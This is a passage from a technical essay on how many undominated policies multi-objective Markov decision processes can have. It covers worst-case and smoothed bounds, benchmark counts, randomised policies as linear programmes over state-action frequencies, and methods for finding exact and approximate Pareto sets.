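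By the same reasoning, if all transition probabilities are multiples of $1/m$ and the other assumptions hold, every expected total is a multiple of $1/m^d$, so there are at most $(R\,d\,m^d+1)^{q-1}$ undominated vectors. For a fixed $m$, the number of vectors grows at most exponentially with the horizon, while the number of contingency plans grows doubly exponentially. Even exponential growth would make a complete list impractical over a long horizon.

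Without a last step, the number of undominated policies can be infinite. In the earlier single-state example with a discount factor of 1/2, any infinite sequence of choices is a policy, and its first total can be any number from 0 to 2. Restricting the agent to stationary policies limits the number to at most $A^S$, which may still be very large. *On Finding Compromise Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (Perny and Weng, 2010) cites Hansen for problems in which the number of undominated deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

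### Counting the submarine's options

The effect of chance on a less artificial problem can be seen in a submarine simulation that Mandow and colleagues adapted from Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test on a grid with 11 rows and 10 columns. The submarine starts in the top left corner and moves right or down until it reaches the bottom of a column, where it finds a treasure. Of its two objectives, one subtracts a point for each move and the other adds the value of the treasure. As before, the submarine sometimes moves right by chance when it chose down, or down when it chose right.

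To see how the number of vectors grows, they solved the problem with only the leftmost column, then with the two leftmost columns, and so on. They used exact backward recursion without discounting.

| Columns | Vectors in the standard version without chance | Vectors with chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 56 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,542 |
| 6 | 6 | 34,243 |
| 7 to 10 | 7 to 10 | no exact answer within 96 hours |

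The standard version satisfies all four assumptions behind the polynomial bound, while the new version violates only the assumption that actions have deterministic results.

The counts rise quickly because the planner has to combine sets of vectors. In a cell where both moves are possible, either action can lead to either neighbour, so the planner pairs every vector from the cell on the right with every vector from the cell below. Up to the fifth column, each count is larger than the square of the one before. The sixth count is far smaller than the square of 3,542, which is about 12.5 million.

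The full grid has at most 110 cells, so a planner with a single reward would solve it almost instantly. The problem is difficult only because the planner must find every undominated vector. An agent that needed only one could take the shortest route and break any ties by the value of the treasure.

### Worst cases and typical cases

The chains are worst cases, designed to produce long lists. If options had random values instead, few of them would be undominated. Suppose there are $n$ options, each with two independent random scores, and we sort them from best to worst on the first score. The $k$-th option is undominated only if it beats all the earlier ones on the second score, which has probability $1/k$. The expected number of undominated options is therefore

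$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n\ \approx\ \ln n+0.58.$$

This comes to about 5 for a hundred options and only about 21 for a billion. In simulations of one-step choices with random average rewards, *Stochastic Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) similarly reports four or five undominated options with two objectives, and more than 27 with five objectives and a hundred options.

Policies are not independent random options, though, because two policies that differ at a single step share most of their rewards. *Smoothed analysis* takes this into account. It adds a little random noise to the numbers in a worst-case problem and estimates the expected number of undominated solutions. René Beier and Berthold Vöcking began applying it to this question in 2004, and *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization* (Röglin, 2020) reviews the results.

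Beier and Vöcking studied the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses items to pack and wants a high total value and a low total weight. The chain with doubling rewards is the same problem in different words. Choosing $(2^i,0)$ over $(0,2^i)$ is like packing an item, since it adds $2^i$ to the first total at the cost of $2^i$ on the second. Now imagine an adversary who wants as many undominated selections as possible. The adversary sets each item's value exactly, but can only narrow its weight to an interval of length $1/\phi$ between 0 and 1, and the actual weight is a random point in that interval. With $n$ items, the expected number of undominated selections is at most

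$$n^2\phi+1.$$

For thirty items and intervals of length 1/100, this is 90,001. Without the noise, all $2^{30}$ selections, more than a billion, could be undominated.

The formula comes from raising a weight limit from zero and counting how often a selection more valuable than the previous best comes within the limit. Each such selection is a new undominated one. When the limit rises by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, any new undominated selection must include some item that the previous best one left out. Given the weights of all the other items, that item's weight would have to fall in a particular window of width $\varepsilon$, which has probability at most $\phi\varepsilon$. This could be any of the $n$ items, so the chance of a new undominated selection is at most $n\phi\varepsilon$. The limit rises by at most $n$ in total, which gives $n^2\phi$, and the extra 1 in the formula counts the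 empty selection.

The result extends to routes through a network with $m$ links, where the expected number of undominated routes is at most proportional to $m^2\phi$. It therefore covers deterministic planning with a fixed horizon, because such a problem is a network whose links are the actions available in each state at each step. Only one of the two objectives has to be noisy, and the other can be any function of the route.

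With more than two objectives, the bounds are much weaker. For $q$ objectives, of which all but one are noisy, Röglin gives the two main results as

$$O\big(n^{2(q-1)}\phi^{q(q-1)/2}\big)\quad\text{and}\quad O\big(n^{2(q-1)}\phi^{q-1}\big).$$

Ankur Moitra and Ryan O'Donnell proved the first bound in *Pareto Optimal Solutions for Smoothed Analysts* (2010), improving on a 2009 result by Röglin and Teng. Brunsch and Röglin proved the second, which requires noise whose probability density has a single peak, in *Improved Smoothed Analysis of Multiobjective Optimization* (2011). Both bounds are polynomial for a fixed number of objectives, but for small problems they may exceed the total number of possible selections. With thirty items, three objectives and $\phi=100$, the second formula gives 8.1 billion, ignoring its constant factor, although only about a billion selections exist. With a hundred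 items it gives $10^{12}$, far below the $10^{30}$ possible selections.

These bounds assume independent noise in every coefficient, which doesn't suit the many planning problems where most rewards are exactly zero. The submarine, for instance, finds treasure only at the end of a run. Brunsch and Röglin show that the expected number stays polynomial even if no noise is added to the zeros, though the exponents are much larger.

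### Does noise help when there is chance?

A more serious problem is that the proofs represent each solution as a list of zeros and ones showing which items or links it uses. When actions have uncertain results, a policy uses each link only with some probability, so the list contains fractions. Röglin mentions an extension to whole numbers from 0 to $k$, with a bound proportional to $n^2k^2\phi$. But after $d$ coin flips, the probabilities are multiples of $1/2^d$, so turning them into whole numbers requires $k=2^d$, and the bound grows like $4^d$.

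A better proof would not remove this difficulty in every case. Suppose the chain has a discount factor of 1/2 and noise changes each reward of 1 by up to 6% in either direction. Later choices could cancel the effect of an earlier one only through a long run of identical actions, so every policy that never takes the same action three times in a row is undominated, whatever the noise. Over thirty decisions there are 2,692,538 such policies, all with different vectors, and the number grows by about 62% with each further decision. The noise doesn't prevent this growth because discounting shrinks it along with the rewards. The chain with random endings behaves the same way.

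*The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies smoothed analysis to Markov decision processes with random transitions, but it studies how long policy iteration takes with one reward when both the rewards and the transition probabilities are perturbed. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) also studies running time, for two-player games without chance moves. Neither result bounds the number of undominated policies.

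A problem's structure can sometimes limit the number of undominated policies when noise can't. Luo and Pappas study a sensor that decides at each moment whether to transmit, aiming to keep both the estimation error and the number of transmissions low. Transmissions sometimes fail. If the sensor distinguishes twenty possible ages of the last successful update, it has $2^{20}$ stationary policies, or about a million. But every policy at a corner of the undominated surface transmits exactly when the last update is older than some threshold, and there are only 21 such policies. If the sensor can't use lotteries, other deterministic policies may also be undominated.

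Yang (2026), in *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning*, notes that the number of corners can grow faster than any polynomial, even in deterministic problems with only a few objectives. However, Yang's count allows objectives to have negative weights, so it may include some dominated vectors.

Even when the final list is short, it may take a long time to compute. Röglin cites a 2017 result by Fritz Bökler and colleagues showing that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can always find all undominated routes with two objectives in time polynomial in the size of the network and the length of the list. One reason for caution about White's recursion is that its intermediate sets may be larger than the final one.

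### Adding objectives

Adding an objective never reduces the number of undominated vectors. A policy that was undominated before can now be dominated only by a policy that matches it on all the old objectives and beats it on the new one, so at least one policy with the same totals on the old objectives remains undominated. The number of new vectors depends on how the objectives are related. An objective that always rises and falls with an existing one adds none. If the new objective is the exact opposite of an existing one, a policy can dominate another only if the two tie on both, because any gain on one is a loss on the other.

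*Bridging the Evaluation Gap* (Peer, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives exact counts for a range of route-finding problems, none of which involves chance. Each search ran for up to 24 hours, and the medians and maximums below exclude searches that didn't finish.

| Problem | Objectives | Median number of undominated solutions | Largest number | Unfinished searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York roads | 2 | 94 | 808 | 0 of 100 |
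| New York roads | 3 | 9,291 | 352,448 | 0 of 100 |
| New York roads | 4 | 47,458 | 1,226,887 | 31 of 100 |
| New York roads | 5 | 69,567 | 1,695,842 | 40 of 100 |
| Grids with random costs | 2 | 563 | 779 | 0 of 49 |
| Grids with random costs | 3 | 139,474 | 313,847 | 0 of 49 |
| German roads | 10 | 2,734 | 211,259 | 3 of 100 |
| Robot arm | 2 | 50 | 258 | 0 of 100 |
| Robot arm | 8 | 107,825 | 1,161,690 | 9 of 100 |

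With two objectives, the number of undominated solutions is small even on large networks. The median search on the New York network, which has 264,346 junctions, took 0.04 seconds. A third objective multiplied the median count by about 100 on the New York roads and about 250 on the random grids. On the grids, it also raised the median running time from under 4 seconds to more than 20 minutes. The recorded increases from the fourth and fifth objectives are smaller, but they are probably too low, because the unfinished searches probably had some of the longest lists.

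These counts are well below the polynomial limit. Costs on the random grids are integers from 1 to 10, so for routes of 600 steps the limit would be 5,401 with two objectives and about 29 million with three. The largest counts were 779 and 313,847.

The New York figures for two objectives partly reflect the choice of distance and travel time. These have a correlation of 0.96 across road segments, so a short route is usually also a quick one. The additional objectives, which are changes in elevation, the number of roads at each junction and the number of segments, are much less closely related to the first two. The German roads show the same effect. Several of their ten objectives, including distance, energy use and the price of fuel, have correlations above 0.95, and the median count is lower than for New York with three objectives. The German network is also much smaller, with 10,000 junctions,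 so correlation may not explain the whole difference.

However, low correlation between objectives doesn't always produce many undominated paths. Peer and colleagues also tested video-game maps on which the two objectives were a short path and little exposure to guards. The average correlation between them was 0.06, but the median number of undominated paths was only 90.

Röglin describes an even smaller count from an earlier study of the German railway timetable. With travel time, fare and number of changes as the objectives, no pair of stations had more than eight undominated connections. Röglin suggests that the count may be so small because the objectives are correlated, and notes that the smoothed bounds don't take this correlation into account.

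The number of objectives can therefore be a poor guide to the number of undominated policies. Restricting three weights to the range from 0.2 to 0.5, as in the reply to the cake objection, replaces three objectives with six. But each of the six is a mixture of the original three with positive weights, so any policy that was dominated before is still dominated, and the list of undominated policies can only stay the same or get shorter.

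## What changes when policies may be randomised

All these counts are for agents that never randomise. An agent that may randomise has infinitely many policies to choose from, but its undominated set is often much easier to describe and compute.

Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, give the example of a commuter who can cycle to work or try to catch a train during a strike. The commuter wants a better than 90% chance of arriving within 40 units of time and an average journey of less than 27 units. No deterministic policy achieves both, but the commuter can do so by choosing randomly at the start of the day between always waiting for the train and switching to the bicycle after two failed attempts to catch it.

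The commuter could also randomise at each step instead of holding one lottery at the start. Kuhn's theorem implies that both methods can produce the same behaviour if memory is unlimited. However, a lottery at the start would need uncountably many deterministic policies to imitate an agent that flips a coin at every step forever. Matching only the expected totals takes far fewer policies. Main and Randour prove that if every policy has finite expected totals, a lottery over at most $k+1$ deterministic policies can produce any attainable value vector, where $k$ is the number of objectives.

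Lotteries help an agent only when it is balancing objectives. With a single reward, a lottery is never better than the best policy in it. Main and Randour show that the same is true when objectives are strictly ranked, so an operator who puts flood safety first and uses electricity only to break ties gains nothing from a lottery.

### Policies as frequencies

Randomised policies are easy to compute with because we can describe them by how often they use each action. Let $x_t(s,a)$ be the probability that, at decision $t$, the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. These probabilities are the policy's *state-action frequencies*. If $\alpha(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, they satisfy

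$$\sum_a x_1(s,a)=\alpha(s),\qquad \sum_a x_{t+1}(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x_t(s,a),\qquad x_t(s,a)\ge 0.$$

The first equation fixes the start. The second requires the probability of being in a state to equal the probability of arriving there from the previous step. Since every condition is linear, the permitted frequencies form a *polytope*, a bounded solid with flat faces, usually in many dimensions. The value vector is linear in the frequencies too:

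$$V_i=\sum_{t}\sum_{s,a}x_t(s,a)\,r_i(s,a).$$

In the reservoir, under the policy of using the turbines first and the canal second, the turbines have frequency 1 at the first decision. At the second, the canal has frequency 1/4 and waiting with a low reservoir has frequency 3/4. The policy's value is therefore (2.4, 0.8) + 1/4 × (0.8, 2.4) = (2.6, 1.4), as before.

Mifrani and Noll prove that the correspondence also works in reverse. Any numbers that satisfy the constraints are the frequencies of some policy, which takes action $a$ in state $s$ at decision $t$ with probability

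$$\frac{x_t(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}x_t(s,a')}.$$

If the denominator is zero, the agent never reaches that state at that time, and it doesn't matter what the policy prescribes there.

Suppose the reservoir operator tosses a coin once, at the start, to choose between the turbine-only policy A and the canal-only policy B. Each kind of release has a frequency of 1/2 at the first decision and 1/8 at the second. The formula turns these frequencies into a policy that tosses a new coin whenever the reservoir is full. Only this new policy can switch from turbines to canal, but both ways of randomising are worth (2, 2).

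This conversion also removes the need for memory. The frequencies of a policy that depends on the past still satisfy the constraints, so some randomised Markov policy has the same value vector. In Mifrani's counterexample, a randomised Markov policy attains the vector (30.0, −7.8), which no deterministic Markov policy attains.

Finding undominated policies is now a linear programme with several objectives. The planner searches the frequencies that satisfy the constraints for those with undominated value vectors. For 1,000 states, 10 actions in each and 100 decisions, the programme has about a million variables and 101,000 equations. It grows only in proportion to the horizon, whereas the sets in White's recursion can double in size at every decision.

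### Corners, faces and weights

The corners of the polytope are the deterministic Markov policies, if we treat policies that differ only in unreachable situations as the same. The reservoir's nine policies are the corners of a four-dimensional solid. Mapping each point of this solid to its value vector projects the solid onto a triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 3). The undominated set is the side between (3, 1) and (1, 3). The value vectors (2.6, 1.4) and (1.4, 2.6) also lie on that side, so the policies that achieve them are still undominated. The planner no longer has to list those policies, because lotteries between A and B give the same values.

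Undominated vectors lie on the boundary of the set of attainable vectors, since from any interior point the agent could do slightly better on every objective. With $k$ objectives, each flat piece of the boundary has at most $k-1$ dimensions. As Luo and Pappas point out for average costs, the agent can therefore reach any undominated vector by mixing at most $k$ deterministic policies, whereas it may need $k+1$ for an arbitrary attainable vector.

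In a linear programme with several objectives, a solution is undominated if and only if it maximises some weighted sum of the objectives in which every weight is strictly positive. This result is often called *Isermann's theorem*, but Mifrani and Noll, who apply it to policies, credit it to a 1973 paper by Evans and Steuer.

One half of the theorem holds because a policy that dominates another has a higher weighted sum for any positive weights. The other half depends on the polytope's flat faces. Suppose the attainable vectors instead filled a round disc with centre (0, 0) and radius 1. The point (1, 0) would be undominated, but it maximises only the sum that gives the second objective no weight. Near that point, the agent can gain on the second objective while losing far less on the first, so it would choose a different point if the second objective had any positive weight. A polytope has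 only finitely many faces, so the loss per unit of gain can't shrink gradually towards zero.

An undominated policy that is best for some strictly positive weights is a *supported* policy. If the agent may randomise, every undominated policy is supported. If it may not, some are unsupported, as the five vectors from the worked backup show. With weight $w$ on the first objective and $1-w$ on the second:

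| Value vector | Weights for which it is best |
|---|---|
| (3, 0.5) | $w$ from 0.6 to 1 |
| (2.5, 1) | none |
| (2, 2) | $w$ from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| (1, 2.5) | none |
| (0.5, 3) | $w$ from 0 to 0.4 |

At $w=0.6$, both (3, 0.5) and (2, 2) score 2, while (2.5, 1) scores 1.9. An even lottery between the first two gives (2.5, 1.25), which is better than (2.5, 1), and this is also why the convex coverage set left (2.5, 1) out. In *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, Li, Ju and Shroff state the link between Pareto optimality and positive weights for any set of vectors. The five vectors here show that this is too general, but the paper uses the link only for polytopes, where it holds.

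Whether the agent should give up (2.5, 1) depends on the earlier dispute about gambles. Suppose each policy yielded its totals with certainty rather than on average. The lottery would then lead to (3, 0.5) or (2, 2), neither of which is better than (2.5, 1). An agent that accepts Negative Dominance would therefore not prefer the lottery, while an agent that ranks policies by their expected totals would.

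Lotteries also have practical drawbacks. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) notes that randomised systems are harder to debug because their behaviour is difficult to reproduce. People often dislike lotteries in medicine, and manufacturers want all copies of a product to have the same design.

Lotteries can also do harm, because a lottery between two undominated policies may itself be dominated. In the worked backup, a coin toss between (3, 0.5) and (0.5, 3) is worth (1.75, 1.75), which is worse than (2, 2) on both objectives. An agent can therefore safely settle unranked choices by tossing a coin only if the same positive weights make all the policies it mixes best. In the reservoir, it can safely toss a coin between A and B. But in the example with X and Y, a coin toss between the policies worth (5.5, 0) and (0, 5.5) has an expected value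 of (2.75, 2.75), when the agent could have had (5, 5).

### How many corners remain

A randomising agent usually has infinitely many undominated policies, but a planner can describe them all by listing the corners of the undominated set and the faces that join them. This can make the description much shorter. In the version of Hansen's chain where rewards double at each step, the $2^d$ undominated vectors all lie on the line from $(2^d-1,0)$ to $(0,2^d-1)$, and lotteries between the two policies at the ends cover the whole line. With thirty steps, two policies replace more than a billion. The same happens with discounting or random endings, because in those versions too every policy has the same combined total.

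Mifrani and Noll give a less artificial example. An engineer chooses a design for each of two parts of a system, and wants low cost and high reliability. The parts come up in random order, and the design for a part may depend on whether it comes first or second. With five designds for each part, there are 625 deterministic policies. In a hundred random problems, an average of 12.5 of these were undominated. With a hundred designs for each part, there are 100 million policies, but the average rose only to 30.7.

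Even these numbers make the undominated set look more complex than it is. In the one case that Mifrani and Noll list in full, the ten undominated policies have only seven distinct value vectors. Three of the seven lie halfway between two others, apart from rounding, so only four are corners.

In the worst case, the number of corners depends on whether there is chance. Take a deterministic problem with two objectives, $S$ states and $A$ actions, and let $w$ rise slowly from 0 to 1. Each corner is the best route for some range of $w$, so we can count corners by counting how often the best route changes. Fix the state that the agent is in halfway through. The best route through that state joins the best first half to the best second half, so it changes only when one of the halves does. There are $S$ possible halfway states, so doubling the horizon multiplies the number of corners by at most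 $2S$. For $T$ decisions, the number is at most

$$SA\,(2S)^{\lceil\log_2 T\rceil}.$$

When $S$ and $T$ grow together, this bound grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Dan Gusfield found a bound of this type for shortest routes in 1980, and in 1983 Patricia Carstensen constructed networks that come close to it.

With chance, the number of corners can grow exponentially. Suppose an agent moves between two places, P and Q, and at the end it receives (1, 0) if it is at P or (0, 1) if it is at Q. At P, it chooses where to be at the next step. At Q, a fair coin decides, and the agent receives a bonus of $4^{-n}$ on both objectives when $n$ steps remain. Working backwards from P gives these corners:

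| Steps remaining | Corners of the undominated set | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 2 |
| 2 | the same, and (0.75, 0.75) | 3 |
| 3 | the same, and (0.9375, 0.4375), (0.4375, 0.9375) | 5 |
| $n$ | | $2^{n-1}+1$ |

To see why the number of gaps between corners doubles, compare P with Q for each weight $w$. Let $h_n(w)$ be the best weighted sum available from P minus the best available from Q. Then

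$$h_n(w)=\tfrac12\,|h_{n-1}(w)|-4^{-n},\qquad h_0(w)=2w-1.$$

Taking the absolute value folds the graph at zero, and subtracting the bonus moves the folds below zero, so the new graph crosses zero twice as often. At each crossing, the agent at P switches destination, which creates a new corner. With thirty steps there are 536,870,913 corners, so lotteries don't guarantee a short list. Katta Murty showed in 1980 that linear programmes in general can have exponentially many corners of this kind. However, the bonuses that create the corners in this example shrink quickly. With thirty steps remaining, the smallest bonus that affects the list is less than $10^{-17}$.

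### Walking from corner to corner

A planner can find the corners without examining every deterministic policy, because the undominated set is connected. It chooses any positive weights and solves the resulting single-reward problem to find one undominated corner. It then moves along the edges of the undominated set until it finds no new corners. Mifrani and Noll test each neighbouring corner by solving a small linear programme with one objective. A similar programme finds weights that make a given policy best, so the user can see what trade-off the policy implies.

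Li, Ju and Shroff describe the neighbours more simply for discounted problems without a last step. They prove that the policies at the two ends of an edge almost always differ in only one state. If two deterministic policies differ in one state and the agent randomises between their actions there, the value vector moves along a straight line as the probability changes. If the policies differ in several states and the agent randomises in all of them, the value vector usually follows a curve, in which case the two policies can't be the ends of an edge.

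"Almost always" excludes problems whose numbers happen to match exactly, such as the reservoir problem. In that problem, policies A and B are at the two ends of an edge but differ at both decisions.

Each round of Li, Ju and Shroff's algorithm starts from a known undominated corner:

- It evaluates every policy that differs from this one in a single state. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, there are $S(A-1)$ of them.
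- It discards those that another neighbour dominates, and computes the convex hull of the rest together with the current corner. The hull is the smallest solid with flat faces that contains them all.
- It keeps the faces at the current corner that are undominated, and adds their other corners to the list of corners to visit.

With two objectives, the calculation amounts to comparing exchange rates. In the worked backup, changing the action in one state can move the value from (3, 0.5) to (2, 2), (2.5, 1), (1, 2.5) or (1, 2). The next corner is (2, 2), because moving there gains 1.5 units of the second objective for each unit of the first given up, while the other moves gain at most one.

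From there, the walk gets stuck. The policy worth (2, 2) takes a sure action and never reaches the two states that follow the gamble, so changing its actions there doesn't affect its value. To get to (0.5, 3), the walk would have to change the actions in all three states at once. Li, Ju and Shroff avoid this by assuming that the agent has some chance of starting in every state. Changes in the two later states then affect the value slightly, and the walk can make them one at a time before returning to the gamble.

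With three or more objectives, a list of corners isn't enough to describe the undominated set. An edge can be undominated even when no larger face containing it is undominated. This happens even in a random problem with four states, three actions and three objectives. The algorithm therefore checks faces of every dimension.

This saves time over Optimistic Linear Support, the main alternative for finding corners, which solves a new single-reward problem for each corner and has to work out which weights to try next. In tests with five or eight states and four objectives, the running time of Optimistic Linear Support rose much faster than that of the corner-walking algorithm, and it took hours on a grid with only 20 cells.

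Most of the saving in computation probably comes from not having to search for new weights. Li, Ju and Shroff instead attribute it to planning taking much more computation than evaluating a policy. By their estimates, though, evaluating one policy takes about $S^3$ operations per objective, so evaluating all of a corner's neighbours takes about $S^4A$. Solving a single-reward problem takes about $S^4A+S^3A^2$, which is at most twice as much unless there are more actions than states.

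They also counted corners in random problems with three objectives, 10 to 50 states and 10 to 20 actions. The number of corners grew roughly in proportion to $S^3A$, so doubling the states multiplied it by about eight. The largest problems had about $10^{65}$ deterministic policies but no more than a few thousand corners. Such problems seem to behave very differently from the example with P and Q, though random transition probabilities and rewards may not resemble those of practical problems.

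For problems that run forever, where an agent cares about its average cost per step, Luo and Pappas define frequencies as long-run proportions of time. The proportion of time spent in each state must equal the rate of arrival there, and the proportions must add up to 1. They assume that under any policy the agent eventually settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. The frequencies that meet these conditions form a polytope, and the policies at neighbouring corners always differ in exactly one state.

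To reach a point on an edge, the agent randomises only in that state. The two policies may return to the state at different rates, so the probability of choosing a policy can differ from the share of time spent following it. Suppose the first policy returns every 2 steps and the second every 10. If the agent tossed a fair coin at each visit, it would spend five times as long following the second policy as the first. To divide its time equally, it has to choose the first policy with probability 5/6 at each visit.

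Luo and Pappas's example of a sensor that decides when to transmit an estimate also shows why a planner might want the edges. At one transmission success rate, a single policy is best for every penalty per transmission from 108.7 to 178.1, so trying many penalties in this range would keep producing the same corner. Luo and Pappas then add a penalty for hardware wear that rises non-linearly with the average transmission rate. The best policy now randomises between two corners, and no weighted sum would single it out.

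### Hitting a target

Sometimes a user wants a policy that meets a minimum for each objective. In the reservoir example, no deterministic policy provides at least 2 units of both electricity and irrigation, but tossing a coin to choose between A and B does. When policies may be randomised, each minimum adds one linear inequality to the constraints on frequencies, so a planner can find a suitable policy, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) gives polynomial-time methods for long-run averages, including one for deciding whether a given vector is undominated.

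This can become harder when the objectives are probabilities of visiting different sets of states, because the agent may have to remember which sets it has already visited. Delgrange and colleagues report that the task is PSPACE-hard if the number of such objectives can grow. It still takes polynomial time for any fixed number of objectives.

Without randomisation, it is hard to decide whether a policy can meet given targets, even with two objectives. Delgrange and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete for deterministic memoryless policies. They credit the corresponding result for discounted rewards to a 2006 paper by Krishnendu Chatterjee, Rupak Majumdar and Thomas Henzinger.

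The proof turns a puzzle about adding numbers into a planning problem. For example, the numbers 2, 3 and 7 add up to 12, so chance sends the agent to one of three places with probabilities 2/12, 3/12 and 7/12. In each place, the agent chooses between two goals. A deterministic policy can reach each goal with probability 1/2 only if some of the numbers add up to 6, and none do. For a long list of large numbers, no known method can determine in polynomial time whether such a policy exists. Memory wouldn't help, because the agent makes only one choice and already knows everything that has happened from the place it is in. But if the agent may toss a coin in each place, it can reach each goal with probability 1/2 whatever the numbers are.

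Despite this result, an undominated policy is easy to find. The probabilities of the two goals always add up to 1, so every policy in this example is undominated, including the one that always chooses the first goal. The difficulty comes from requiring the agent to achieve one particular trade-off without lotteries, and a preferential gap imposes neither requirement.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and planners can still find deterministic policies for some large problems. Delgrange and colleagues expressed the search for deterministic memoryless policies as linear programmes in which some variables must be whole numbers, then ran a commercial solver on them. They computed or approximated the undominated sets for 13 benchmarks, some with tens of thousands of states. Many of these benchmarks had more than $10^{10{,}000}$ deterministic memoryless policies.

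## Approximating the undominated set

Many of the vectors on these long lists are almost identical, as in the chain with discounting. An *approximate set* leaves most of them out. For every available policy, it holds one that is at most a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ worse on each objective. Formally, a list $L$ of attainable vectors is an approximate set if, for every attainable vector $v$, there is some $w$ in $L$ with

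$$v_i\le(1+\varepsilon)\,w_i\quad\text{for every objective } i.$$

In that case, $w$ *covers* $v$. The definition assumes that more is better and that no total is negative.

In the reservoir example with deterministic policies and $\varepsilon=0.2$, two policies are enough. Turbines-then-canal, at (2.6, 1.4), covers the turbine-only policy at (3, 1), because 1.2 × 2.6 is more than 3. Canal-then-turbines covers the canal-only policy in the same way.

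### Why a short list exists

In *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources*, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2000) proved that a short approximate set exists for almost any problem with several objectives, such as choosing which websites to query based on cost, delay and the quality of the results. They divide the range of each objective into bands, with the top of each band $1+\varepsilon$ times the bottom. These bands divide the space of value vectors into boxes. Any two vectors in the same box cover each other, so it is enough to keep one undominated vector from each box that contains any.

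If totals lie between 1 and 1,000 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, each objective has 73 bands. With two objectives, the planner doesn't even need a vector from each of the 5,329 boxes. It can keep the vector with the highest second total in each band of the first objective, which makes 73 at most. In general, if totals lie between $2^{-p}$ and $2^p$ and $\varepsilon$ is at most 1, then for $k$ objectives there is an approximate set with no more than

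$$\Big\lceil \frac{2p}{\varepsilon}\Big\rceil^{\,k-1}$$

members. Here $p$ is roughly the number of binary digits needed to write the totals, so it grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In the chain where rewards double at each step, thirty steps give more than a billion undominated vectors, but 220 of them form an approximate set at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

The number of objectives is in the exponent, so it affects the limit much more. With 73 bands per objective, the limit rises from 73 vectors for two objectives to 5,329 for three and about 28 million for five.

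### Finding the list

Even though a short list exists, a planner still needs a way to find it without first computing the long one. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis show that the planner can do this in polynomial time exactly when it can quickly solve a simpler problem. Given a target for each objective, it must either produce a solution that meets every target or establish that no solution exceeds them all by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. To build the short list, the planner can solve this problem at every corner of the grid and keep the solutions it finds.

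If the agent may randomise, a linear programme over state-action frequencies can be used to approximate the undominated set. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger (2006), in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Objectives*, did this for discounted rewards. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, did the same for the probabilities of events, such as a server eventually answering every request. Without discounting, the expected number of visits to a state can be infinite, so they first removed the states from which the agent can't reach any goal. Chatterjee and colleagues left open the case of long-run averages, which *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* later settled. For a fixed number of objectives, all these methods take time polynomial in the size of the problem and in $1/\varepsilon$,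 though the running time for long-run averages also depends on the size of the largest reward.

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis prove a more general result for problems with linear objectives in which any mixture of two solutions is also a solution. For a fixed number of objectives, approximating the undominated set takes polynomial time if and only if approximating the best solution for a single objective does. So an agent that can randomise and accepts small errors can list its undominated options in polynomial time whenever an agent with one reward can plan in polynomial time.

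Deterministic policies are harder, because the planner can't mix them and the linear programme no longer gives the right answer. The proof that exact targets are hard to meet with such policies relies on large numbers whose last digits matter, but an approximation ignores those digits. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis show that, for problems without mixtures, a planner can approximate the undominated set in polynomial time if it can find a solution with any exact total in time polynomial in the values of the numbers, rather than in how many digits they have. Finding routes through a network meets this condition, and so does planning with a fixed horizon in a world without chance.

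Foote and Chu prove in *Polynomial Time Approximate Solutions to Markov Decision Processes with Many Objectives*, a Berkeley student project, that stationary deterministic policies don't meet this condition unless P = NP. They start from the Hamiltonian path problem, which asks whether some route through a network visits every place exactly once. Their agent earns 1 for each move and may stop at any place. A stationary policy that returns to a place repeats its route forever, so the agent can earn one particular total only by visiting every place once and then stopping.

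A small change to the puzzle proves that approximation is hard for these policies, which failing a sufficient condition does not. Suppose there are $n$ places and $n$ decisions. The agent wants to leave by an exit and to make as many decisions as possible before leaving. A stationary policy can leave on the last decision only if it has visited every place once. If such a policy exists, any approximate set with $\varepsilon$ below $1/n$ must contain one. A method that ran in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ would therefore solve the Hamiltonian path problem in polynomial time.

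The difficulty comes from the ban on memory, since an agent that can count its decisions can walk in circles and leave at the end. If policies may use memory, the horizon is fixed and rewards are nonnegative, White's recursion can produce an approximate set. The planner keeps one vector per box at each state, and prunes the same way each time it adds another possible next state to its partial sums. The boxes must be narrow enough that the loss factors from all the prunings multiply to at most $1+\varepsilon$.

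For a hundred decisions, two possible next states per action, two objectives and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this takes about 14,500 vectors per state if all sums lie between 1 and 1,000. Doubling the horizon only doubles this number if the range of sums stays fixed.

### Rounding at every step

Mandow and colleagues use a simpler method. After each backup, their planner rounds every entry of every vector to a fixed precision $\delta$, then deletes duplicates and dominated vectors. If rewards vary by at most $R$ and there are $q$ objectives, each state's set after $n$ rounds has at most

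$$\Big(\frac{Rn+1}{\delta}\Big)^{q-1}$$

members. The reasoning is the same as for whole-number rewards in a world without chance, because rounded totals can take only so many values. With rewards between 0 and 10, a thousand decisions and a precision of 0.1, the limit is about 100,000 vectors for two objectives.

They tested it on the submarine problem, with the same limit of 96 hours as for the exact recursion.

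| Precision | Vectors with six columns | Hypervolume with six columns | Columns solved | Vectors with all ten columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 34,243 | 252.6 | 6 | – |
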